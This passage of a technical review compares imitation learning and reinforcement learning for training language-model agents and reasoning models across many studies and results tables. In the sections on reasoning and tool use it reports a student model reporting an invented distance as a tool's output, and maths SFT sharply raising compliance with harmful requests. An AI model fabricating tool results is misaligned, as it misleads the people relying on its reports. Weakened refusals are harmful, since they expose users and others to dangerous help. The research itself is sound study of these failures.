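| 3,000 full teacher recordings | 36.0% |
| 961 full recordings and 961 corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 full recordings and 961 corrections | 40.0% |

Training on about 1,900 recordings helped the student more than training on 3,000 when half of the 1,900 began in situations the student had reached itself. But the corrections had to come from the teacher. The 32B student's score fell sharply when it trained on its own successful attempts, and a 7B student gained little or nothing. Even with the teacher's corrections, the 32B student scored 31.8% instead of 40.0% when it also trained on its own turns before the handover.

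It is less clear that the corrections worked by rescuing attempts that had gone off course. If they had, more attempts should have ended with a patch. In an analysis of failed attempts, 17.6% ended without a patch after training on 3,000 full recordings, compared with 18.1% for the best student. In both cases, about half of the attempts without a patch were stuck in loops. The corrections may instead have taught the student to search and edit better in the situations it tended to reach.

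Li and colleagues compared cloning with several alternatives, starting from the same models. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher and scored the students on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they could build on their system. In the AggreVaTe-style method, the student acts up to some turn and the teacher finishes the task. In the DAgger-style method, the teacher takes a smaller share of the turns as training proceeds.

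| Method | Available training tasks | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 293 | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful recordings | 2,338 | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 2,338 | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 2,338 | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 2,338 | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The GRPO result is weak evidence because GRPO had about an eighth as many tasks and the starting models rarely succeeded. The comparison between SFT and the DAgger-style method is more informative because both rely on the same teacher. Plain SFT achieved a little over 70% of the DAgger-style method's total gain at both model sizes. Training in the student's own situations added the rest, which was 4.4 points at 4B and 6.4 at 8B, or roughly 20 and 30 more tasks solved. The DAgger-style method added this without using test results in training, whereas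 the SFT recordings had all passed the tests.

Li and colleagues also compared the 4B student's token probabilities with the teacher's during the student's own attempts. SFT at first reduced the average divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but as training continued the divergence rose to about 0.126, still well below its starting value. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10. Training for too long on one set of recordings can apparently make a student worse at imitating the teacher in the situations the student reaches itself.

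These results are unlike the worst case behind the T² bound, in which one mistake ruins everything after it. After SFT, the 4B student submitted a patch on 97.6% of tasks, up from 52.1%. Its failures were mostly wrong solutions, edits to the wrong file and code that would not run. An early mistake can lead to any of these, but most attempts did not continue without submitting a patch until they ran out of turns.

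### How much correction a student needs

Having a teacher finish every attempt requires many teacher turns, and the last part of a long completion contains situations the student would seldom reach. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests having the teacher take over for only a few turns and training the student on the teacher's actions whether or not they lead to success.

The largest gain came on 70 command-line tasks with a limit of 32 turns. A Qwen3-8B student trained on 760 full demonstrations and 760 three-turn corrections scored 5.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4) than the best of the students trained on up to 15,209 full demonstrations alone, and the teacher's work cost 83% less. Single-turn corrections did 7.8 points worse, perhaps because one action from the teacher is too little to show the student how to recover.

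If errors compound as the classical argument suggests, correcting them should help most on the longest tasks. On HotPotQA, where attempts last at most five turns, corrections of two turns added only 0.5 points over the best student trained on full demonstrations. On ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 turns, even full continuations gave no clear improvement over the best such student (1.1 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.8). The three environments used different students and teachers, so these results do not rule out compounding, but the number of turns alone does not predict the benefit of corrections.

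### The length of the recordings

Cutting recordings short creates another kind of gap between training and use. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-8B on the same recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2, with each recording cut to roughly its first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They ran each trained model eight times on every task in the original version of Terminal-Bench.

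| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Of these, after recovering from a failure | Tasks solved at least once | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 | 51 |

The student trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop too early. Those recordings rarely included the later stages of a task, where the teacher notices and fixes failures. Longer recordings led to more successful recoveries, so at least some of an imitator's difficulty on long tasks comes from recordings that omit these stages. Developers can fix that part of the problem with longer recordings, without reward or on-policy practice.

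The benefit stopped at 12,000 tokens. With 16,000, the student succeeded about as often but took 12.7 turns per success on average, up from 10.8, and Dang and colleagues describe it as overly persistent. They attribute the limit to the variety of late situations. Attempts at a task begin in much the same place but diverge over many turns, so a fixed number of recordings contains few examples similar to any given late situation.

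They then trained a student on short recordings first and added only the continuations to which that student assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126, and the method also helped on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The selected continuations may have been closer to what the student would have done, which would reduce covariate shift without a live teacher, or they may just have been cleaner recordings.

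Raoof and colleagues got better student models by dropping whole recordings that had fewer than five turns. The two results are compatible, since short recordings can be poor examples even if the end of a very long one adds little.

### Practice and reward

No experiment completely separates the effect of practice from the effect of reward, because a student learns from practice only if something indicates what it should have done. The closest alternative is to have a teacher provide that signal instead of a reward.

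The most direct estimate comes from Peng and colleagues' software agent, which gained 4.7 points from practice with a teacher, or about 60% of the combined gain, and the other 3.2 from outcome reward. DAgger-style training produced similar gains of 4.4 and 6.4 points over SFT. These exceed the 3.2 and 3.6 points that RL added after SFT in Peng and colleagues' 30B agent and Song and colleagues' 32B agent, though the smaller DAgger-trained students had more room to improve. Practice therefore probably accounts for somewhat more than half of what RL adds to a trained imitator on ordinary software repair.

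However, this estimate depends on the order of the steps, since reward alone did about as well when Peng and colleagues collected more attempts. The two signals partly replace each other. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports a similar overlap on HotPotQA, where two versions of RL matched the accuracy of a student trained with one-turn corrections but needed 4.5 and 5.6 times as much computing. A teacher can point to a better action directly, while RL has to find one by trial. Lauffer and colleagues tried to train a student on its own successes and failed, which suggests that practice with a crude success filter and no teacher may not help at all.

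All the on-policy methods need a teacher that can respond during training. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as costly and hard to scale because it requires repeated attempts by the student and an outside teacher. A developer who has downloaded 100,000 recordings of GLM-4.7 cannot use any of these methods without also running GLM-4.7. The success of these methods is therefore evidence that agents can learn from a teacher instead of a reward, but not that a fixed set of recordings is enough.

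A fixed set of trajectories can supply part of the benefit if it includes attempts in which the teacher made mistakes and recovered. Tao and colleagues' error masking uses such attempts. Developers can also save and share on-policy corrections, as Lauffer and colleagues did. But these corrections start from one student's mistakes, so they become less relevant as that student improves or when a developer uses them to train a different one.

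## Whether imitation generalizes as well on reasoning problems

A student can face unfamiliar situations because of its own mistakes or because the task has changed. For example, a user may rename a command, pose a harder problem or ask about a subject the recordings don't cover. Researchers call such changed tasks out-of-distribution, and according to a well-known slogan, RL prepares a model for them and SFT does not. Most of the evidence comes from puzzles and exam questions with a single correct answer, which are easy to score in large numbers.

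### The original claim

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested both methods on two tasks with changeable rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In street navigation, the model followed written directions through a real city. It was trained to choose compass directions such as "northeast", then tested on choosing turns such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

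The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then with either more SFT or RL, using equal computing for both. In two further tests, they kept the rules but changed what the model saw. A model trained on black cards got red ones, and a model trained to navigate in New York had to navigate in other cities. In the table, the navigation scores for new rules count correct steps, and the other scores count completed tasks.

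| Test | After first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new rule | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities other than New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

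RL raised every score, while further SFT lowered them all. But in the card game with new rules, RL added only about three points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The evidence for the slogan comes at least as much from SFT's losses as from RL's gains.

Part of RL's gain also came from letting the model revise its formula after a checker reported whether it was right. RL added 5.99 points on the new card rule with up to ten checks, but 0.48 with one. Part of the skill that carried over to the new rule may therefore have been correcting rejected answers.

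RL also depended on imitation. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every RL run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not extract a result from. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance on the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one.

### Varying the instructions

A navigation score of 1.3% is suspiciously low for a student model that had just scored 80.8%. Perhaps it could still find the route but kept answering with compass directions, which the new rules did not accept.

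Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this idea on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban moves called "up", "down", "left" and "right", then prompted it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Its success rate fell from 98% to zero. When they kept the prompt asking for numbers but changed the scoring to accept only the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the instruction about what to call the moves, which never changed in training.

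To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied that part. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four moves with random words and stated what each word meant. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, moves as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J, Q and K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
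|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failures on renamed moves. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts also resolve the failures in the original paper, but their results only partly support that. On the original paper's own rule change, shown in the last column, varied prompts raised the score by only one point. The student could follow a new rule if it led to familiar numbers, but not if it required arithmetic with face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Reasoning fixed this problem and helped most on harder puzzles.

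The table gives weaker evidence for SFT's lead over RL than for SFT's recovery. In Sokoban, RL rewarded the model for choosing the same move as a solver program rather than for solving the puzzle, so the reward was not an outcome reward. The other model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after RL, which suggests that the training went poorly. RL also did better than SFT in one comparison, where Llama solved 37% of five-card problems after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

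### Training for longer

Moving to a new subject is a harder test of generalization than changing a rule. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on programming, science and instruction following. They used 20,480 problems with long worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. The student was the base model Qwen3-14B-Base.

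One pass through the data produced the familiar result of large gains in mathematics and small or negative ones elsewhere. The researchers then trained for eight passes. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Training so far | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| A quarter of a pass | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
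| One pass | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Eight passes | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

Answers became much longer during the early drop. On science questions, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 23,000 and later shrank to about 9,000. The student seems to have learned to imitate the length of its teacher's reasoning before it learned to reach a conclusion. Researchers who stop training after one pass can therefore mistake the effects of incomplete training for a limit of SFT.

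The data mattered as much as the duration of training. When Ren and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's solutions with human-written ones of uneven quality, the programming score fell to 20.4% and performance on even basic mathematics got slightly worse. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the programming score to 43.8% and the competition mathematics score to 41.7%. The game teaches hardly any mathematics, but its solutions involve repeatedly trying an approach, checking it and going back. These habits seem to transfer to other subjects more readily than facts do.

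A small student model with 1.7 billion parameters benefited much less. It gained about 12 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, but got worse at mathematics, science and programming. In one example, it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached its length limit.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including competition mathematics (66.0% against 19.7%) and science (63.3% against 51.2%). As with the software agents, the comparison is uneven because only the SFT student had a stronger model to copy. The two methods also used different amounts of compute.

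### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

GRPO with eight attempts per problem trains on all eight solutions, correct or not, while SFT usually trains on one solution per problem. Hou and colleagues asked whether this difference explains why RL generalizes better.

RL on about 17,000 problems, all in mathematics, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. These benchmarks covered subjects such as science, medicine, planning and everyday physical reasoning.

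The solutions for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model from the same developer, and from the model that RL had just produced. With one correct solution per problem, SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse elsewhere. Models trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B averaged 34.9 on the twelve benchmarks, and those trained on solutions from the RL-trained model averaged 38.7. The best mixture, with 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained model, reached 40.1.

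Hou and colleagues then changed the amount of data in steps. First they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the RL run had solved at least once. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and the general average rose, perhaps because training on solutions to problems far beyond the student's ability does more harm than good. Next they gave each problem as many correct solutions as it had received during RL, about 39,000 in total, and SFT performed nearly as well as RL. Finally they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers to match the total number of attempts in RL, about 138,000.

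| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The best mixture beat RL's score of 43.8 by 0.6 points, or about one standard error. Hou and colleagues ran each kind of training once, so the result supports a tie rather than a win for SFT. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for RL.

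Even after training on 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B, the student was seven points behind RL. Stopping training too early may explain some of that gap. Hou and colleagues made one pass over the data with a low learning rate, much like the setting in which Ren and colleagues saw the weakest transfer.

A student can learn from solutions with wrong answers, even though SFT treats every token as a target, because the reasoning in them can be mostly sound. A model that graded 10,000 wrong solutions from each source rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of them, and a second model did so in 82%. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones, the general average fell only from 43.7 to 43.4. They replaced only a tenth of the wrong solutions, so the test does not show that correctness is irrelevant.

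With total training held about constant, the general average fell as models made more passes over fewer distinct solutions. Ren and colleagues found the reverse, with eight passes over 2,560 solutions beating one pass over 20,480. The results may differ because a student probably needs several passes to learn from long solutions by a much stronger model, but not from solutions by a model closely related to it.

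### Rare methods or readable answers

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of scale to rare solution methods. They had a model label the method in each solution, such as factoring or a parity argument, and it found 138 kinds, a few very common and most rare. A dataset with one solution per problem included 101 of them, a dataset with eight per problem included 132, and the solutions generated during RL included 137. On their account, a question in another subject may need a rare method, and a student model that has seldom seen that method will not use it.

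The paper supports this with a theorem about a very simple transformer. Each question has K correct answers, each reached by its own method, and the SFT data heavily favors one of them. RL rewards all correct answers alike, so it learns them about equally and does well whichever method a new question requires. SFT is guaranteed to do well only on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the data, and it answers at most half of the questions correctly when the required method makes up less than 1/K. With K = 100, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

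The theorem better explains why lopsided data hurts than why more data helps. Its thresholds apply to each method's share of the data, and drawing more solutions from the same model does not, on average, raise a rare method's share. At most four methods can each have a 22% share, so the guarantee could never cover all 100 methods.

The experimental evidence is also limited. In a direct test, Hou and colleagues removed solutions that used rare methods from the training data, and the resulting student used those methods less. On MMLU-Pro, it used them successfully 40 times, compared with 108 for a student trained on the full mix. If these counts cover all of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, the 68 extra successes amount to about half a percentage point. By comparison, the gap between RL and a student trained on one solution per problem from the RL-trained model was 26 points.

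Answers that the scoring program could not read may explain more of that gap. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%, and the student of Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Bad reasoning alone would not produce a score that far below chance, so unreadable answers are the most likely cause. When Ren and colleagues used a prompt that told the same original model exactly how to write its answer, it scored 34.8%.

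The effect on the overall comparison is large. The table separates MMLU-Pro and its close variant, MMLU-Pro+, from the other ten benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All twelve | The two MMLU-Pro tests | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 15.1 | 37.5 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 1.0 | 41.7 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, 70% RL-trained model | 40.1 | 18.2 | 44.5 |
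| RL | 43.8 | 38.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten benchmarks, the best small SFT dataset already matched RL, which suggests that SFT may need far fewer than 138,000 solutions to match RL's reasoning. This result also weakens the rare-method account, because Hou and colleagues measured the use of rare methods on the two tests where unreadable answers were probably most common. Writing answers in the expected form is still a useful skill, and RL carried it over to new tests better than SFT on a small dataset did.

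### Staying close to the original model

The main rival explanation is that SFT may damage a model's unrelated skills more than RL does. RL mostly shifts probability among things the model already does. SFT trains on the recorded solution even when the model was very unlikely to produce it, so it may have to change the model a lot, and larger changes are more likely to cause such damage.

Lin and colleagues summarize two studies that support this. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics also improved other abilities, while SFT often worsened performance on non-reasoning tasks. Their RL models' outputs also stayed closer to the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL, and that this accompanied a larger shift in the model's outputs.

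Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, locate the problem in the loss itself. For a recorded token with probability p, the gradient of the SFT loss is

$$-\nabla \log p = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

SFT can be seen as a form of RL that gives a reward for matching the recording and multiplies it by 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded token. The multiplier is 100 for a token at 1% and 1.1 for a token at 90%. The proposed remedy multiplies each token's loss by p, treated as a constant. Ordinary SFT pushes up the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability, and the size of the push is 1 − p, or 0.99 for the unlikely token and 0.10 for the likely one. With the correction, the values are about 0.01 and 0.09, so the model hardly changes in response to recorded tokens it considered unlikely.

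On five mathematics benchmarks, a small mathematics model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% with the correction. However, Wu and colleagues trained on solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which also supplied the uneven human-written solutions that did harm in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Ignoring surprising tokens may work well on this data because many of those tokens are bad. The tests covered the same subject as the training, so they provide little evidence of transfer.

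Hou and colleagues' results partly fit the idea that closeness matters, since the RL-trained model started from the same weights as the student and taught it better than the stronger Qwen3-14B. But keeping a student close to its original weights does not fully explain how well it generalizes. Lin and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, which helped less than varied prompts did and sometimes lowered scores on harder puzzles. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, scores outside mathematics fell early in training and then rose above their starting level, even though longer training presumably moved the student further from its original weights. They did not measure that distance.

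The two accounts seem to conflict, because rare methods are by definition unlikely and closeness to the student favors likely text. They may be compatible if the method and the wording matter separately. A parity argument written by a model closely related to the student uses an unusual method in familiar wording, so a dataset of many such solutions would offer variety without forcing the student to change how it writes.

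How much forgetting matters also depends on what the model had already learned. Ren and colleagues started from models with no assistant training, in which a higher score mostly reflects new ability. Even in these models, SFT on mathematics weakened one existing behavior, resistance to harmful requests. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of the harmful requests tested before training and 53.7% afterwards, but only 23.3% when the training solutions left out the long reasoning. Closeness should matter more for a finished assistant, which has much more to forget.

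### From single answers to long tasks

These experiments refute the slogan as a general claim about SFT. With suitable data and enough training, the ordinary SFT loss produced students that followed new instructions, solved harder puzzles and improved in subjects they had not trained on. But the best results of both Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues relied on solutions by RL-trained models, so the experiments do not show that SFT would do this without RL. In the clearest exception, Sokoban with varied prompts, a search program supplied the moves, and the student learned to follow renamed commands but not to solve harder puzzles.

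It is uncertain whether the same recipe would work for an agent repairing software. An exam question does not test how a student handles the results of its earlier actions. In Sokoban, each move is a separate short problem because the prompt shows the student the whole grid every time, even though the game takes many moves and a bad push can be permanent. A software agent has to work out the state of a project from a long history that includes its own mistakes.

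Covering rare methods also becomes harder as tasks grow longer. If one useful method appears in 1% of solutions, 138,000 solutions should contain about 1,400 examples. If a task needs two such methods, and they occur independently, only about 14 solutions will show both. A student may be able to combine methods it learned separately, but these experiments did not isolate that ability. Each recording also takes more resources to produce. Hou and colleagues capped RL attempts at 8,192 tokens, whereas a software trajectory is often four times as long and needs a working environment.

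Wrong attempts may also be less useful for training agents than for training models on reasoning problems. A mathematics solution with one slip near the end is mostly good reasoning, but in a failed repair an agent may edit the wrong file for dozens of turns. Adding partly successful attempts improved Tao and colleagues' results by about a point, but Lauffer and colleagues' student model got worse when trained on its own turns.

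## Whether imitation generalizes as well in agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools depends on names and rules that other people can change. A company may rename a function or retire a service after the training trajectories are recorded. If SFT memorizes and RL generalizes, an SFT-trained agent should keep calling the old function, and an RL-trained agent should read the new description. Experiments with tools partly support this prediction, but RL-trained agents also develop rigid habits. SFT does much better when developers vary the recordings.

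### Calling the right function

The broadest comparison covers six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained each model on three public collections of function calls (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and on a mixture of all three. They used SFT, GRPO, or SFT on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. They then tested each model on 1,000 new examples from each collection and counted an answer as correct only if it reproduced every reference call.

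SFT scored highest in 15 of the 18 settings where the training and test examples came from the same collection. In the 54 settings where they came from different collections, GRPO scored highest in 29, SFT in 19 and the combination of the two methods in 6. GRPO's average lead over SFT in those 54 settings was less than one point.

However, 18 of the 54 settings tested a model trained on the mixture against a collection in that mixture, which is hardly transfer. In the other 36, GRPO scored highest in 25 and led SFT by about 1.4 points on average. That small average conceals large differences in both directions, as some of the scores on xLAM show:

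| Model and training data | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Glaive | 68.1% | 43.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Glaive | 76.6% | 68.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ToolACE | 76.6% | 75.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, ToolACE | 78.3% | 81.5% | 57.0% |

GRPO damaged existing skills less often than SFT, but sometimes more severely. SFT left the model worse than before training in 24 of the 36 settings, mostly by less than four points. GRPO did so in only 6, but three of those losses were 19 points or more. Mixing the data mattered more than the choice of method, and SFT on the mixture improved on the untrained model in 17 of 18 tests.

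SFT's lead on familiar data may depend on Laskar and colleagues' use of LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they updated all the weights of the 4B model instead, its score fell from 88.0% to 80.4% on xLAM, from 30.4% to 22.8% on ToolACE and from 47.6% to 44.1% on Glaive. All three lower scores are below GRPO's.

The study provides little evidence about outcome reward over long tasks. Its reward gave a weight of 0.2 to valid format, 0.3 to choosing the same functions as the reference answer and 0.5 to giving them the same arguments. It therefore measured agreement with a recorded call, not whether the call achieved anything. Both methods learned from the same recorded answers. SFT copied them, while GRPO generated guesses that a program compared with them. The tasks were also too short to give a model much chance to go wrong and recover. Training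 examples required an average of 1.69 function calls in xLAM, 0.79 in ToolACE and 0.34 in Glaive, where most examples needed no call at all.

### When the tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded outcomes in a study they call OpenAgent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a simulated environment with twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool returned a place's coordinates from its name, and another returned a phone number from coordinates. Problems took one to six steps. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones so the model could not answer from memory.

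Lv and colleagues trained one copy of the model by SFT on correct solutions and another by GRPO, with 80% of the reward for the right final answer and 20% for correct format. They then changed the environment in ways that neither copy had seen in training. The table gives the accuracy of the final version of each copy. In the rows from synonyms to replacements, each score is an average over three tools, which the researchers altered separately.

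| Change at test time | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| A synonym replaces the tool's name | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| A random code replaces the tool's name | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| A familiar tool's new description rules out its old use | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| The tool returns an error, but another tool would work | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| The tool returns an error that names its replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
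| The tools depend on one another in reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The same kinds of problem, in a medical setting | 59.2% | 87.8% |

SFT made the model rely on familiar tool names. When a tool kept its name but its description ruled out the old use, the SFT model still called it about 18% of the time on average. The RL model did so about 4% of the time, the same as before training. The SFT model also handled error messages badly. In one example, the distance tool returned an error stating that it now required a setting of 3 instead of 2. The RL model repeated the call with the new setting, while the SFT model looked up an unrelated phone number.

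Lv and colleagues trace this to SFT's demonstrations, in which every call succeeds. A model can copy such recordings perfectly without ever changing its plan in response to a tool's reply. Zhai and colleagues' templated search demonstrations had the same defect. During RL, the model made bad calls, received error codes and lost reward if it ignored them. Some of RL's advantage in this study may therefore come from exposure to failed calls, which recordings could also include.

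The gap between RL and SFT also depends on the length of training. Lv and colleagues write that both methods become more brittle as training continues, but their figures for the misleading descriptions show this only for RL. The RL model kept 89% of its normal accuracy at the first saved checkpoint and 75% at the last, while the SFT model went from 53% to 60%. RL's lead therefore shrank from 36 percentage points to 15.

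When the tools' dependencies were reversed, the RL model's score fell by about 48 points and the SFT model's by about 43. In training, for instance, the model had to find a place's coordinates before it could get the phone number. In the test, a tool returned the phone number directly from the name, and the old route no longer existed. Both models often followed the old order even though the tool descriptions set out the new one. Training with rewards had taught the RL model to read names and error messages more carefully, but not to work out a new plan from the documentation.

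Both models also rarely refused unsolvable tasks. Before training, the model refused 12.2% of problems in which a necessary tool had failed and no other could replace it. After SFT, it refused 0.2%. When the distance tool was unavailable, the SFT model reported 10,343.2 meters as though the tool had returned that figure. The RL model acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, but assumed a distance of 10,000 meters and gave that as its answer. In another attempt, it correctly declined to answer.

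Lv and colleagues blame outcome reward because every training problem had an answer, so the model could sometimes earn reward by guessing but never by refusing. But the training problems are as much at fault as outcome reward, since developers could add unsolvable problems and reward the model for refusing them.

The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and twelve simple tools. To check that the results were not caused by the simulation, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and trained both models again. The RL-trained model still handled new names and redirections better, and both models still rarely refused.

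SFT's dependence on names also appears in a wider range of tasks. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments without changing what the actions did. Each action kept a full description, so an agent could still find out how to use it. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an older agent, AgentLM-14b, scored 61.2 with the action names from its training, but only 4.4 and 3.1 with two sets of new names. In one WebShop test, an SFT-trained agent kept writing "click" after the environment had listed "find" and "press" as the valid actions.

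SFT can leave an agent worse than an untrained one when the names change. On ALFWorld, the simulated household, SFT raised Qwen3-8B from 46% to 51% with the original names. With the two sets of new names, the trained model scored 36.5% and 37.5%, while the untrained model scored 47% and 52%. On WebShop, however, SFT raised the same model from 10.8 to 86.4, and it still scored above 80 with either set of new names. Gu and colleagues confirmed the weakness in SFT but did not test whether RL avoids it.

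### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

A renamed tool still does the same job, but an agent that moves to a harder task or a new environment may need to act differently. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well RL's gains carry over in both cases. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (question answering with a search engine), TextCraft (a text game about crafting items) and BabyAI (a grid world).

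They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. The table shows that model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After RL on easy tasks | After RL on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
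| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

RL on easy tasks produced 64% to 94% of the gain from RL on hard tasks. Much of what the model learned must therefore have been how to operate in the environment, which helps with both kinds of task.

Very little of the gain from RL carried over to other environments. RL raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the other four. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points.

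The average again combines large gains and losses. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to write better search queries and pick out the relevant results. Training on BabyAI lowered the same score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. This resembles the SFT agents' dependence on familiar names, except that RL produced this dependence.

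Training in several environments worked better than training in one and relying on transfer. A 7B model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell by only 0.2 points. RL on a single environment clearly does not produce a generally capable agent, but Xi and colleagues included no SFT agents in these comparisons, so imitation might transfer better or worse than RL.

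To explain what does carry over, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, distinguish skills, such as writing a valid search command, from behaviors that span several turns, such as checking a result before declaring a task finished. They propose that pretraining and SFT supply most of the skills, and that RL mainly changes how the agent combines them. A habit of checking results could help in any environment, but only if the agent also has the skills that environment requires.

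Their evidence comes from command-line tasks in which an attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test. They tried to predict which attempts had succeeded and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual skills predicted success at about 0.55, while behaviors predicted it at 0.64 after SFT and 0.74 after RL. This fits their account, but it is only a correlation, and an agent may check its work more because the attempt is already going well. The result also doesn't show that only reward can teach these behaviors, since recordings contain them too.

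Outcome reward may also generalize poorly because the checker is wrong. Yao and colleagues found at least one fault in more than 60% of the environments in a public collection, including tests too weak to catch a bad solution. They trained on fewer than 30% of the environments and added a penalty for repetitive loops. With these changes, RL's gains were on average 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Faulty training environments may therefore explain some of RL's failures to generalize.

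### Adding changes and errors to the recordings

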